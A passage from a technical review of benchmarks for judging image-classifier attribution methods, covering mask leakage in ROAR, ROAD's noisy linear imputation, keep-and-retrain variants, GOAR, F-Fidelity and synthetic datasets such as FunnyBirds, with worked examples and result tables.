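| Grey, empty background | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Invisible, empty background | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Invisible, background with an arrow | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row, the whole outcome comes from pixels that are still in the image, yet the feature information is zero. The identity is correct, but its terms don't cleanly separate the pixels' contribution from the mask's when both carry the same information.

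Leakage can make a useless explanation look perfect when the test removes the least relevant features and keeps the rest. In an example from Rong and colleagues, the explanation masks pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network can tell the classes apart by the position of the gap, so accuracy stays at 100%, the best possible score in this test. Madsen and colleagues argued, for text, that leakage can only make an explanation look worse than it is, which holds when the test removes the most relevant features instead.

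### Classifying photographs from their masks

To measure how much real masks reveal about the class, Rong and colleagues applied eight attribution methods to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes. They used integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, each on its own and combined with SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad or VarGrad. They then trained new networks on the masks alone, without the images' pixel values.

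A network trained only on masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients reached almost 80% accuracy. The original network had about 85% on complete photographs, and guessing would give 10%. When Rong and colleagues retrained networks on photographs with this method's most relevant pixels replaced by the mean colour, accuracy never rose above 76%. Those networks could see both the mask and the remaining pixels, so the remaining pixels seem to have contributed little.

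A correct explanation can produce an informative mask, since an explanation of "sunglasses" may well trace a pair of sunglasses. The mask distorts the score only if the retrained network can detect it, so Rong and colleagues trained a small network with three convolutional layers to label each pixel as original or filled in. When the removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, this network made almost no errors, which puts the mitigating term close to zero.

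### Noisy linear imputation

Their replacement for the mean colour, noisy linear imputation, estimates each removed pixel from its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac16\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac1{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

The direct neighbours get twice the weight of the diagonal ones, and the eight weights add up to 1. Some of the neighbours may be missing too, so the method writes one equation for every removed pixel and solves all the equations together. Each equation involves at most nine pixels, so the system is sparse and quick to solve even when most of the image is missing.

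Take two adjacent removed pixels, $a$ and $b$, on either side of a vertical edge. All the known pixels in $a$'s column and to its left have brightness 60, and all those in $b$'s column and to its right have brightness 120. The equations are

$$a = 60 + \tfrac{b}{6}, \qquad b = 90 + \tfrac{a}{6}$$

with the solution $a \approx 77$ and $b \approx 103$. The true values were probably 60 and 120, so the fill-in keeps the edge but softens it.

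A network could learn to detect pixels that are exact averages of their neighbours, so the method adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the solution. With this noise, the three-layer network was much worse at distinguishing which pixels were original.

That result may overstate how well interpolation hides the mask. The test removed pixels at random, but many attribution methods select whole regions. A large region filled by interpolation is noticeably smooth. A ResNet-18 may also detect traces that a three-layer network cannot.

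### Agreement between versions of the test

When removed pixels were filled with the mean colour, the ranking of methods depended heavily on the order of removal. In tests on retrained networks, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients ranked worst of the four versions when the most relevant pixels were removed first, but best when the least relevant were removed first. With noisy linear imputation, all four versions kept the same rank in both orders, and the SmoothGrad version was best.

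For all eight methods, Rong and colleagues measured agreement with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They repeated the study on Food-101 with a ResNet-50, training more than 1,000 networks. They also tried a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to fill gaps with realistic content:

| Rankings compared | CIFAR-10: mean colour | Noisy linear | GAN | Food-101: mean colour | Noisy linear | GAN |
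|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both removal orders, retrained networks | −0.01 | 0.61 | 0.32 | −0.26 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Both removal orders, original network | 0.01 | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.32 | −0.03 | −0.44 |
| Retrained and original, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Retrained and original, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.54 |

The last two rows support skipping the retraining. On both datasets, the original network with noisy linear imputation gives rankings of the attribution methods similar to those from retrained networks. On CIFAR-10, ROAD took 33 seconds per method, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

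The evidence that the removal orders agree is weaker. On Food-101, noisy linear imputation improved the agreement for retrained networks but reduced it for the original network, from 0.32 to −0.03. The recommended form of ROAD uses the original network, so it was less consistent on Food-101 than the ordinary deletion test. Rong and colleagues point out that the attribution methods' accuracy curves were often very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. Duan and colleagues also found that noisy linear imputation failed to make rankings agree.

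The GAN hid the mask best, so it should have produced the most consistent rankings if visible masks were the main reason that removal orders disagreed. But on CIFAR-10, its rankings were much less consistent than those from noisy linear imputation. Other flaws in the GAN could explain this, such as painting new patterns onto a dog and producing artifacts when most of the image was missing. Still, something besides hiding the mask probably contributed to the linear method's consistency.

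### Whether the fill-in restores what was removed

On CIFAR-10, a pixel's correlation is 0.89 with its direct neighbours and 0.82 with its diagonal ones. Averaging the neighbours of an isolated missing pixel therefore recovers much of its value. This raises the same objection as inpainting, because the fill-in may put back the feature that the test is supposed to remove.

This can't happen for an ideal retrained network. The fill-in is computed from the kept pixels, the mask and random noise, so it can't contain more information about the class than the kept pixels and the mask do together. Filling with the mean colour already gives the network both. A smoother fill-in can make the information easier to use, but it can only preserve or reduce the total.

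The original network is different, because it has never learned to work around gaps. Interpolation turns the evidence in the neighbouring pixels into a form that this network can recognise. The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 after removing the most relevant half of the pixels, as ranked by the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients:

| Fill-in | Retrained network | Original network | Gap |
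|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 75.0 | 14.7 | 60.3 |
| Noisy linear | 67.5 | 45.6 | 21.9 |
| GAN | 70.7 | 66.6 | 4.1 |

The fall from 75.0% to 67.5% in the first column is expected when a fill-in hides the mask. In the second column, accuracy rises from 14.7% to 45.6%, partly because the images look more natural and partly because the fill-in approximates the missing pixels. The experiment can't separate these two effects.

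The remaining gap of 22 points also suggests that the images are still unfamiliar to the original network. With 90% of the pixels removed, the gap is 36 points. The high correlations between retrained and original networks show that this shift mostly preserves the order of the methods, which is enough to rank them, but they don't show that the shift is gone.

### Consistency and correctness

A ranking that stays the same in both removal orders isn't necessarily correct, since an alphabetical list of the eight methods would stay the same too. Agreement between two tests is useful evidence only if they are unlikely to share an error, and the versions of ROAD use the same fill-in and the same masks. They could share a bias towards smooth maps. When Song and colleagues repeated their blurring test with ROAD, scores improved in 78 of 81 comparisons.

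Full agreement between the two removal orders may not be desirable. Rong and colleagues note that a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than at finding the most relevant ones, in which case its rank should differ between the two orders.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, tested the ROAD fill-in, with retraining, on artificial data where they knew the correct gradient. The data had 64 features, which averaged 1 in one class and −1 in the other. ROAD gave the same result no matter how much random noise they mixed into the correct gradient. But all 64 features are equally informative, so there is no better or worse ranking for a ranking-based test to detect. The experiment shows that ROAD ignores the size and direction of the scores, but not that it ranks features wrongly.

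Their results on real images are more worrying. When they retrained with the ROAD fill-in on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, every attribution method they tried scored worse than a random ranking. The new fill-in therefore doesn't fix the poor results that basic methods had on ROAR. Cai and colleagues trace those results to the signs of the attribution scores.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for ROAD. Its ROAD score is the symmetric relevance gain of Blücher and colleagues, which subtracts the result for one removal order from the result for the other. The paper computes it with noisy linear imputation at removal rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

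They first scored three meaningless maps on 1,000 ImageNet photographs: one of random values and two that were constant except for one or two pixels. ROAD gave all three low scores. Average Drop, a popular measure that multiplies the image by the map and records how far the model's confidence falls, rated one of them as highly as real explanations. ROAD's success here is little evidence for noisy linear imputation, though. With a random map, both removal orders remove random pixels, so the expected difference between them is zero whatever the fill-in.

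They then compared the scores with known answers. They pasted small geometric shapes onto busy backgrounds, using the same range of backgrounds for every class, so that only the shape could reveal the class. ROAD scores correlated with how closely a map matched the shape's pixels, and with the quality scores from FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove one at a time. ROAD did about as well as Domeniconi and colleagues' new measure on the birds, but worse on the shapes. These correlations are more convincing than agreement between removal orders because the known answers don't depend on ROAD. But matching the shape's pixels is an imperfect standard, since a network might recognise a triangle by its corners alone. The comparison also didn't include the same score with a grey fill-in, so it doesn't show how much ROAD's fill-in contributed.

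Results from Rong and colleagues suggest that subtracting one removal order's result from the other's may matter more than the choice of fill-in in some cases. With half of the pixels removed from CIFAR-10 images, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients has a difference of 35 percentage points between the two orders with noisy linear imputation, and 43 with the mean colour. For the SmoothGrad version of guided backpropagation, the differences are −5 and −2. The first method scores far better than the second with both fill-ins, and the second does no better than a random ranking would.

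Because ROAD uses only the order of the pixels, it can't distinguish a sharp map from a diffuse one. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a heatmap to the power of ⅛, which made most of the image look important, and the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Their own measure, which combines ROAD with two others that depend on the size of the values, fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

### How researchers use ROAD in 2026

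ROAD is now a common supplement to deletion and insertion for images. It is less useful elsewhere because its interpolation relies on neighbouring features having similar values, which is generally not true of columns in a table.

Papers differ in how much of the benchmark they run. *H-Sets* reports only the version that removes the most relevant pixels first. Its new method ranked first for all four networks on both ImageNet and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, but readers can't check whether it would still do so if the least relevant pixels were removed first. The ranking of the other methods changed between datasets. With the network VGG16, Archipelago scored 0.27 and integrated gradients 0.13 on ImageNet, but they scored 0.06 and 0.61 on CUB-200.

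*Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) tests nine attribution methods in both removal orders on satellite images of fire-damaged land. The two orders give identical rankings, which is much better agreement than on CIFAR-10, although the scores of several mid-ranked methods differ by less than the reported margins of error. The paper presents ROAD as a complementary check that reduces some removal artifacts but does not eliminate every distribution shift.

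*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* calls its ROAD results "leakage-aware" but says that it used "a fixed imputer". This seems likely to mean that it tested every attribution method with the same noisy imputer, since the paper averages over random seeds for the imputer's noise. If it instead means that the imputer filled removed pixels with a constant colour, the test has the leak that ROAD was designed to stop.

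The new method in that paper ranks first on both kinds of test, but the rest of the ranking changes. SAMP, a variant of integrated gradients that searches for a better path, came third of ten methods on a ResNet-18 when scored by insertion minus deletion. It came eighth on ROAD, which also subtracts the score for one removal order from the score for the other.

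## Why integrated gradients scored below random under retraining

Integrated gradients has more theory behind it than most attribution methods. Yet it did worse than a random ranking on every dataset in ROAR, which removes the highest-scored pixels and retrains the model. Cai and colleagues think the benchmark is mainly at fault because of how it treats negative scores.

### Features with negative scores

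A pixel gets a negative score if it counts against the class being explained. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so after 90% removal the most negative pixels may be all that is left. They can still be informative. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the negative pixels of a handwritten 7 look like a 1, and in another those of a 9 look like a 4.

Removal can even make such a feature more informative. Suppose half of 100 images belong to class A and half to class B. A certain feature appears in 50 of them, and 40% of those 50 are in class A. The feature makes B more likely, so it scores positive in B's images and negative in A's. Removing the highest-scored features then takes it out of B's images and leaves it in A's:

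| | Class A | Class B before | Class B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Feature absent | 30 | 20 | 50 |

The class has an entropy of 1 bit. Before removal, knowing whether the feature is present reduces this to $H_2(0.4)=0.97$, so the feature carries 0.03 bits about the class. After removal, every image with the feature belongs to A, as do 30 of the 80 images without it. The entropy is then $0.8\times H_2(0.375)=0.76$, so the feature carries 0.24 bits. A classifier that used only this feature could be right 60% of the time before removal and 70% afterwards.

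Cai and colleagues present this increase as a theorem about features that are shared between classes and are more informative about a rival class than about the class itself. The theorem doesn't hold for all such features. Suppose there are three equally common classes, and a feature appears in every image of the rival class, a tenth of the images of the class in question, and none of the third class. Removal cuts the feature's information about the class in question from 0.13 to 0.05 bits, because the feature had been strong evidence against that class. The proof uses a linear approximation that is accurate only when removal changes few images. So negative features can leak information after removal, but how much depends on how the classes share them.

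Negative scores on the object itself may look like mistakes, but the softmax step from logits to probabilities can produce them even in a correct explanation. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" and "wolf" equal logits until it sees pointed ears, which add 1 to the dog logit and 2 to the wolf logit. The ears support "dog", but its probability falls from 50% to

$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^2}=27\%$$

so an explanation of the probability gives the ears a negative score. With more classes, this happens to a supportive feature whenever

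$$1<e^{\xi_y}<\sum_{k\neq y}w_k\,e^{\xi_k}$$

where $\xi_k$ is what the feature adds to the logit of class $k$, $y$ is the class being explained, and $w_k$ is the probability of class $k$ without the feature, given that the class isn't $y$.

### Keeping features and fine-tuning

Cai and colleagues propose several changes to ROAR:

- **|ROAR|** removes features in order of the size of their scores, ignoring the sign.
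- **KEAR** (keep and retrain) keeps the highest-scored features and removes the rest, so higher accuracy is better.
- **KAFT** (keep and fine-tune) continues training the original network on the altered images instead of starting again, using 20% of the training data.
- **KAFT-C** fine-tunes only the classification head, the last layer of the network, with 10% of the data.
- **|RAFT-C|** also fine-tunes only the head, but removes features by the size of their scores, so lower accuracy is better.

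The hundredfold speed-up mentioned earlier for KAFT-C applies when it uses a tenth of the usual training passes. Cai and colleagues always used ten passes in their experiments, so the speed-up was about 30-fold on MNIST (handwritten digits), 80-fold on CIFAR-10 and 300-fold on STL-10 (both small photographs).

The table shows accuracy (%) with 90% of pixels removed:

| Dataset | Ranking | ROAR (lower is better) | KEAR (higher) | KAFT (higher) | KAFT-C (higher) | RAFT-C by size (lower) |
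|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random | 78.6 | 78.6 | 56.0 | 32.9 | 32.9 |
| | Gradient | 88.9 | 94.4 | 87.6 | 59.2 | 22.1 |
| | SmoothGrad | 89.3 | 97.3 | 94.8 | 74.2 | 23.1 |
| | Integrated gradients | 97.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 96.5 | 11.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 63.3 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| | Gradient | 74.1 | 72.6 | 46.4 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
| | SmoothGrad | 84.2 | 83.5 | 62.5 | 23.9 | 20.3 |
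| | Integrated gradients | 79.5 | 83.9 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 19.7 |
| STL-10 | Random | 60.2 | 60.2 | 33.9 | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| | Gradient | 62.2 | 60.4 | 36.3 | 19.2 | 13.2 |
| | SmoothGrad | 65.9 | 62.7 | 37.0 | 19.6 | 14.5 |
| | Integrated gradients | 60.7 | 72.0 | 42.6 | 36.3 | 13.2 |

Integrated gradients came first in every test that kept the top pixels, although its lead over SmoothGrad under KEAR on CIFAR-10 was smaller than the variation between training runs. Removal by size didn't always help, since all three methods were still slightly worse than random on CIFAR-10 at this removal rate.

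Hooker and colleagues had in effect already tried |ROAR| when they squared the scores, which raised the basic methods only slightly above random. The signs of the scores can therefore explain why integrated gradients did worse than random, but not why squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did so much better than both.

Cai and colleagues replied that removing pixels seemed to separate methods better than keeping them only because the comparison mixed signed and unsigned scores. The original Birdsnap results support this. Among three signed methods (the gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad), accuracy varied by 9 points when 90% of pixels were removed and by 7 points when 10% were kept. Adding VarGrad, whose scores are unsigned, widens the range to 56 points for removal but only to 10 for keeping.

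### Integrated gradients on Swin-T

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues tested two pretrained networks, a ResNet-50 and the transformer Swin-T. They added three attribution methods: gradient × input, expected gradients (which averages over many baselines) and smoothed integrated gradients (which adds noise to the points along the path). The table shows accuracy (%) with 40% of pixels removed, after fine-tuning only the head. "Keep" means they removed the pixels with the lowest scores first, and "remove" means they removed those with the largest absolute scores first.

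| Ranking | ResNet-50: keep | Remove | Gap | Swin-T: keep | Remove | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.3 | 43.3 | 0 | 51.6 | 51.6 | 0 |
| Gradient | 36.4 | 32.7 | 3.6 | 49.7 | 54.4 | −4.8 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.0 | 22.6 | 11.4 | 43.8 | 29.8 | 14.0 |
| Gradient × input | 46.2 | 29.2 | 17.0 | 55.9 | 53.5 | 2.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 51.9 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 2.5 |
| Expected gradients | 51.1 | 25.2 | 26.0 | 67.8 | 50.4 | 17.4 |
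| Smoothed integrated gradients | 57.6 | 22.3 | 35.3 | 69.3 | 38.5 | 30.8 |

On Swin-T, integrated gradients was little better than random at picking pixels to keep, and worse than random at picking pixels to remove. Cai and colleagues suggest two causes. The path from the baseline may run mostly through a region where the output is nearly flat, which would make integrated gradients behave much like gradient × input, as it did on Swin-T. Interactions between features may also cancel. For $f(x_1,x_2)=(x_1-x_2)^2$, both features score zero at $(1,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$, because the gradient is zero along the straight path.

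They think noise helps because it takes the path off the straight line, but it doesn't help in their own example, where the gradient $2(x_1-x_2)$ still averages zero under independent noise with mean zero. Expected gradients also recovered much of the lost performance without added noise, so relying on a single baseline may be part of the problem.

### Judging a benchmark by its winner

Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, and they count it in favour of KEAR and KAFT that both produced this ranking. But if we trust a benchmark because it produces the ranking we expected, that ranking can't also be evidence that integrated gradients is the best method.

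The tests also favour integrated gradients because its baseline is the value that replaces removed pixels. Matching fill-ins gave Shapley values a clear advantage in experiments by Blücher and colleagues. Cai and colleagues argue that a mismatch would be unfair, since the scores only have meaning relative to their baseline. Both points are valid, so a neutral choice is hard to find. On MNIST, the match may decide the result. With a black baseline, every black pixel scores zero, so removing the highest-scoring pixels erases the whole digit, regardless of which pixels the network used. Ranking pixels by brightness would have given the same result. The accuracy was 11.35%, which is what a classifier gets by always answering "1".

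The other advantage comes from the signs. A positive gradient means that a brighter pixel would raise the class score, not that the pixel's current value supports the class. In a linear model, a pixel darker than the baseline with a negative weight supports the class, but its gradient is negative, so KEAR removes it early. Cai and colleagues suggest comparing KEAR with ROAR, because a method with correct signs should reach higher accuracy when its top pixels are kept than when they are removed. Integrated gradients passes this check on all three small datasets, while the gradient and SmoothGrad fail it on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Those failures may mean only that the two methods' signs show the effect of brightening a pixel rather than whether the pixel supports the class. When pixels were ranked by attribution size on Swin-T, removing SmoothGrad's top pixels did the most damage.

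The Swin-T result shows that the tests can contradict what their designers expected. But Cai and colleagues blamed the benchmark when integrated gradients did badly on ROAR, and the method when it did badly on Swin-T. They have some support for this, since the Swin-T heatmaps often highlighted uninformative regions. A stronger check would use explanations whose order of quality is known without assuming any method is best.

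### Blurred maps and the data processing inequality

Song and colleagues blame ROAR's results on a preference for smooth heatmaps. Their point that blurring can't add information about the network is a case of a general theorem, the data processing inequality. If someone blurs an attribution map without looking at the model again, then for a given image $x$

$$I(\text{model};\text{blurred map}\mid x)\le I(\text{model};\text{original map}\mid x)$$

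A benchmark that rewarded information about the model should therefore not score the blurred map higher. They tested this on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers and photographs of birds, training five networks for each result. One version blurred the map slightly, and another replaced each attribution score with the highest in its 3×3 neighbourhood. Both changes usually improved results under ROAR and ROAD. The effect was largest on the bird photographs and unclear for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

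The inequality isn't enough to decide the question, because ROAR uses only the order of the pixels, and averaging can improve that order even while it removes information. Suppose that, of four pixels in a row, the first two matter to the model, and a noisy explanation scores the four 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The first and third pixels rank highest. Averaging within each pair gives 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, which ranks the correct two highest. It is not known whether blurring improved the real maps in this way.

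A preference for smooth maps also can't explain why integrated gradients scored below random. Randomly scattered pixels make a grainy mask, so this preference alone should put the random ranking at or near the bottom. The preference could explain why squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, which tended to remove whole objects, did so well. The sign problem and the smoothness bias may therefore account for different parts of ROAR's results. Song and colleagues don't advise against ROAR, but recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are alongside its scores.

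### GOAR

Park and colleagues object to removing whole pixels. Suppose two images from different classes differ by 1 in one pixel, by 2 in another and hardly at all in a third. One explanation scores the pixels $(1,2,0)$, which matches the difference, and another scores them $(2,1,0)$. Under ROAR, the classes stay distinguishable until both informative pixels are gone, so the explanations tie after two removals. The result also depends on the coordinates. If the data were rotated so that the whole difference lay along a single axis, one removal would make the classes indistinguishable.

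Their alternative, GOAR, treats the attribution as a direction:

1. Shift each image a certain distance in the direction opposite to its attribution.
2. Add a little noise, and use a diffusion model to turn the result back into a realistic image.
3. Train a new network on the shifted images.
4. Repeat with larger shifts, and count how many images a network has misclassified at any distance so far.

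The count is cumulative because a large shift can move an image past the other class, making the two distinguishable again. Without step 2, every attribution method did worse than a random direction because the retrained networks learned to recognise patterns left by the shift.

On the 64-feature artificial data described earlier, gradients with less noise mixed in scored better under GOAR, but not under ROAR or ROAD. Park and colleagues also used OpenXAI, a benchmark that compares explanations with a known answer from an interpretable model such as logistic regression. They correlated each test's results with how much an explanation's top features overlapped with the correct ones. On census data the correlation was 0.97 for GOAR, −0.75 for ROAR and −0.48 for EVAL-X, the evaluator trained on random masks. On credit data it was 0.95, −0.63 and −0.52.

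On real images and tables, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad consistently scored best, the reverse of what Cai and colleagues found. The test's design makes this likely, because the gradient is the direction in which a small shift changes the output fastest. Take the earlier linear model $f=2x_1+x_2$ at $(1,3)$. The gradient is $(2,1)$, and integrated gradients with baseline zero gives $(2,3)$. A shift of length 1 against the gradient lowers the output by 2.24, while one against the integrated gradients lowers it by 1.94. Integrated gradients scores better if the test sets features to zero instead, as shown earlier. The OpenXAI results may favour GOAR for the same reason, since the gradient of a logistic model's logit is its coefficients.

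Park and colleagues accept that removing pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank individual pixels. They also note that the diffusion model is slow and may fail to remove smooth patterns left by the shift. Cai and colleagues add that a generative model makes it hard to control what changes in the image.

### F-Fidelity

Zheng and colleagues tried their test, F-Fidelity, on explanations they had deliberately damaged, which is closer to the check that Cai and colleagues' tests needed. F-Fidelity fine-tunes a copy of the model on random masks, which can't leak the class because they are unrelated to any explanation. By default, the masks cover up to 10% of the input. The test then removes a random half of the selected features, or 10% of the input if that is less, and averages the results over 50 draws.

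Fine-tuning on masked images greatly reduced the accuracy that some models lost when pixels were removed. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, setting 10% of pixels to zero lowered a ResNet's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%, while a fine-tuned copy still reached 73.0%. Fine-tuning lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on complete images by 3 percentage points. Masking more of the input during fine-tuning made the copy more robust, but its predictions matched the original model's less often.

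Zheng and colleagues damaged image explanations with random noise in steps of 20%, up to 100%. A good test should give a lower score at each step. The table shows the rank correlation between noise and score when the test removes the top-ranked pixels, where −1 is ideal. R-Fidelity removes a random half of the selected pixels but doesn't fine-tune the model.

| Dataset and explanation | No retraining | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
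|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, squared SmoothGrad | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, squared SmoothGrad | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

R-Fidelity matched F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so removing fewer pixels at random accounted for much of the improvement. Fine-tuning mattered most for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where even F-Fidelity was far from perfect.

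When the tests kept the top pixels instead, all four recovered the correct order in every row. This supports Cai and colleagues' case for keeping features, and does so without assuming that integrated gradients should win. The result was weaker for an LSTM that detects boiler faults from sensor readings, where the correlation, ideally 1 when features are kept, was only 0.36 with retraining and 0.86 with F-Fidelity. On text, the ordinary test without fine-tuning ordered the explanations almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend first checking how much accuracy a model loses when 5% or 10% of its input is missing, and using the simpler test if the loss is small.

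Noise also makes a map grainier, so a test that only rewarded smooth maps could pass this check. However, ROAR gave noisier Grad-CAM maps better scores on both datasets. So the smoothness bias that Song and colleagues found is not universal, and leakage from the shape of Grad-CAM's masks may have outweighed it here.

F-Fidelity is faster than ROAR for comparing several attribution methods because it uses the same fine-tuned copy of the model for all of them. Evaluating two methods on Tiny ImageNet took 67 minutes with F-Fidelity and 123 minutes with ROAR. At the same rates, ten methods would take about 2.3 hours with F-Fidelity and 10 hours with ROAR.

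F-Fidelity can also help estimate how many features an explanation should include. Zheng and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, the score rises as the explanation grows to include all the most important features, and eventually falls as it adds less important ones. They confirmed this pattern on coloured digits that filled 10% to 25% of the image, although the turning points were less sharp than in theory. With the default settings, the fall is guaranteed only once the explanation covers 20% of the input, so the peak may not reveal the size of a smaller object.

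## Test data built so that the right answer is known

Most of the tests so far use ordinary photographs, texts and tables, and try to correct for the distribution shift that removing features causes. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by designing the data themselves. They can train the model on inputs that already have features missing, so that it is familiar with such inputs, or they can construct the data so that they know in advance which features matter.

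Even when a benchmark's designers know which features determine the label, the model may rely on others, as Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) point out in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*. The benchmark therefore also needs evidence that the model learned what the designers intended.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests from another. Each of the ten kinds of object appears in each of the ten kinds of scene, with 1,000 images per pair. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene. A pasted dog should matter much more to the object classifier, and accuracy on altered images confirmed this:

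| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10%. Each classifier did slightly better without the part it was meant to ignore.

Yang and Kim then compared the scores that attribution methods gave the object for the two classifiers. Among the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Yang and Kim also looked at the scene classifier alone, where a pasted dog should score lower than the scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met this expectation most often.

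In a graded version, they pasted a dog into every image of some scene classes, varying the number of classes from one to ten. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When every class had dogs, removing it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect, while guided backpropagation kept highlighting the dog's edges even when the dog didn't help identify the scene.

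Yang and Kim's last test added a patch that looked like a dog but was optimised to leave the classifier's output almost unchanged. Most methods, including integrated gradients, gave the region a much higher score with the patch than without it in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim count these as false positives, but a patch with no net effect can contain parts that affect the output. If the dog's body raises the class score by 3 and its head lowers it by 3, a correct explanation that shows only positive scores will highlight the body. A method that returned the same map for every image would pass this test perfectly, although it would fail the comparison between classifiers.

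### Birds with removable parts

For *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered cartoon birds from 3D models. Every bird has a beak, eyes, feet, wings and a tail, and the designs of these parts can be combined in 2,592 ways. They picked 50 combinations at random as species and rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Leaving out a part reveals whatever is behind it, so there is no gap to fill.

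Half of the training images had a random number of the bird's parts removed, from none to all five. If the remaining parts matched several species, all of those species counted equally as the label. This is random-mask training with body parts in place of pixels, so the model has already seen birds without beaks during training.

They measured how much each part matters to a network by removing the parts one at a time and recording how far the logit of the correct class fell. They then ranked the parts by these drops and by attribution score, and called the agreement between the two rankings correctness, where 1 means the same order, 0.5 no relationship and 0 the reverse order. The overall score averages correctness with two other measures: whether the explanation identifies all the relevant parts and only those, and whether it highlights the appropriate parts when the class being explained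 is a different species.

| Method | VGG16: correctness | Overall | ResNet-50: correctness | Overall | ViT-B/16: correctness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

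The highest overall score among the 24 combinations of network and method was 0.90, for BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results. Correctness was low throughout, with a high of 0.79 for RISE. Hesse and colleagues conclude that either the methods usually find the important parts but can't reliably identify which matters most, or one score per part is too simple a description of these networks.

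The design of the birds may also contribute. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations are used, so a bird that has lost one part still matches a single species most of the time. If the 50 were chosen at random, the chance of a single match would be about 96% after removing the eyes, which come in three designs, and 86% after removing the tail, which comes in nine. An ideal classifier would then still identify the species with certainty whichever part was missing, and the parts' order of importance would depend on differences between logits that the training labels do not determine.

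The reference scores also come from removing one part at a time, so occlusion applied to whole parts would be correct by definition. Shapley values are calculated from every combination of parts, so they could differ from these scores without being wrong.

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables, and tested nine attribution methods. They turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes, then made a time series from each outline by measuring the distance from the bird's centre to each point along it. They scored each explanation by how much it overlapped with the reference scores, with 1 for a perfect match. No method scored above 0.38 on silhouettes or 0.52 on time series.

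The described procedure removes a part by setting its pixels to zero. Black should be an ideal fill-in for a silhouette on a black background, but removing the eyes this way would leave an eye-shaped hole in the head instead of a head without eyes. The reference also gives every pixel in a part the same score, so a method that marks only the edge of a wing scores lower even if the network uses only the edge.

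On a table with three features, the gradient scored 0.98, integrated gradients 0.64, Kernel SHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56. The gradient scored highest largely because of how Miró-Nicolau and colleagues defined the right answer. They restricted each feature to steps of 0.01 and took its importance to be the change in output when it drops by one step, which is almost exactly the gradient times 0.01. The small step keeps the altered input realistic, but the resulting importance measures sensitivity to a slight change, whereas SHAP and LIME estimate the effect of not knowing the feature at all.

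### Tables with a known distribution

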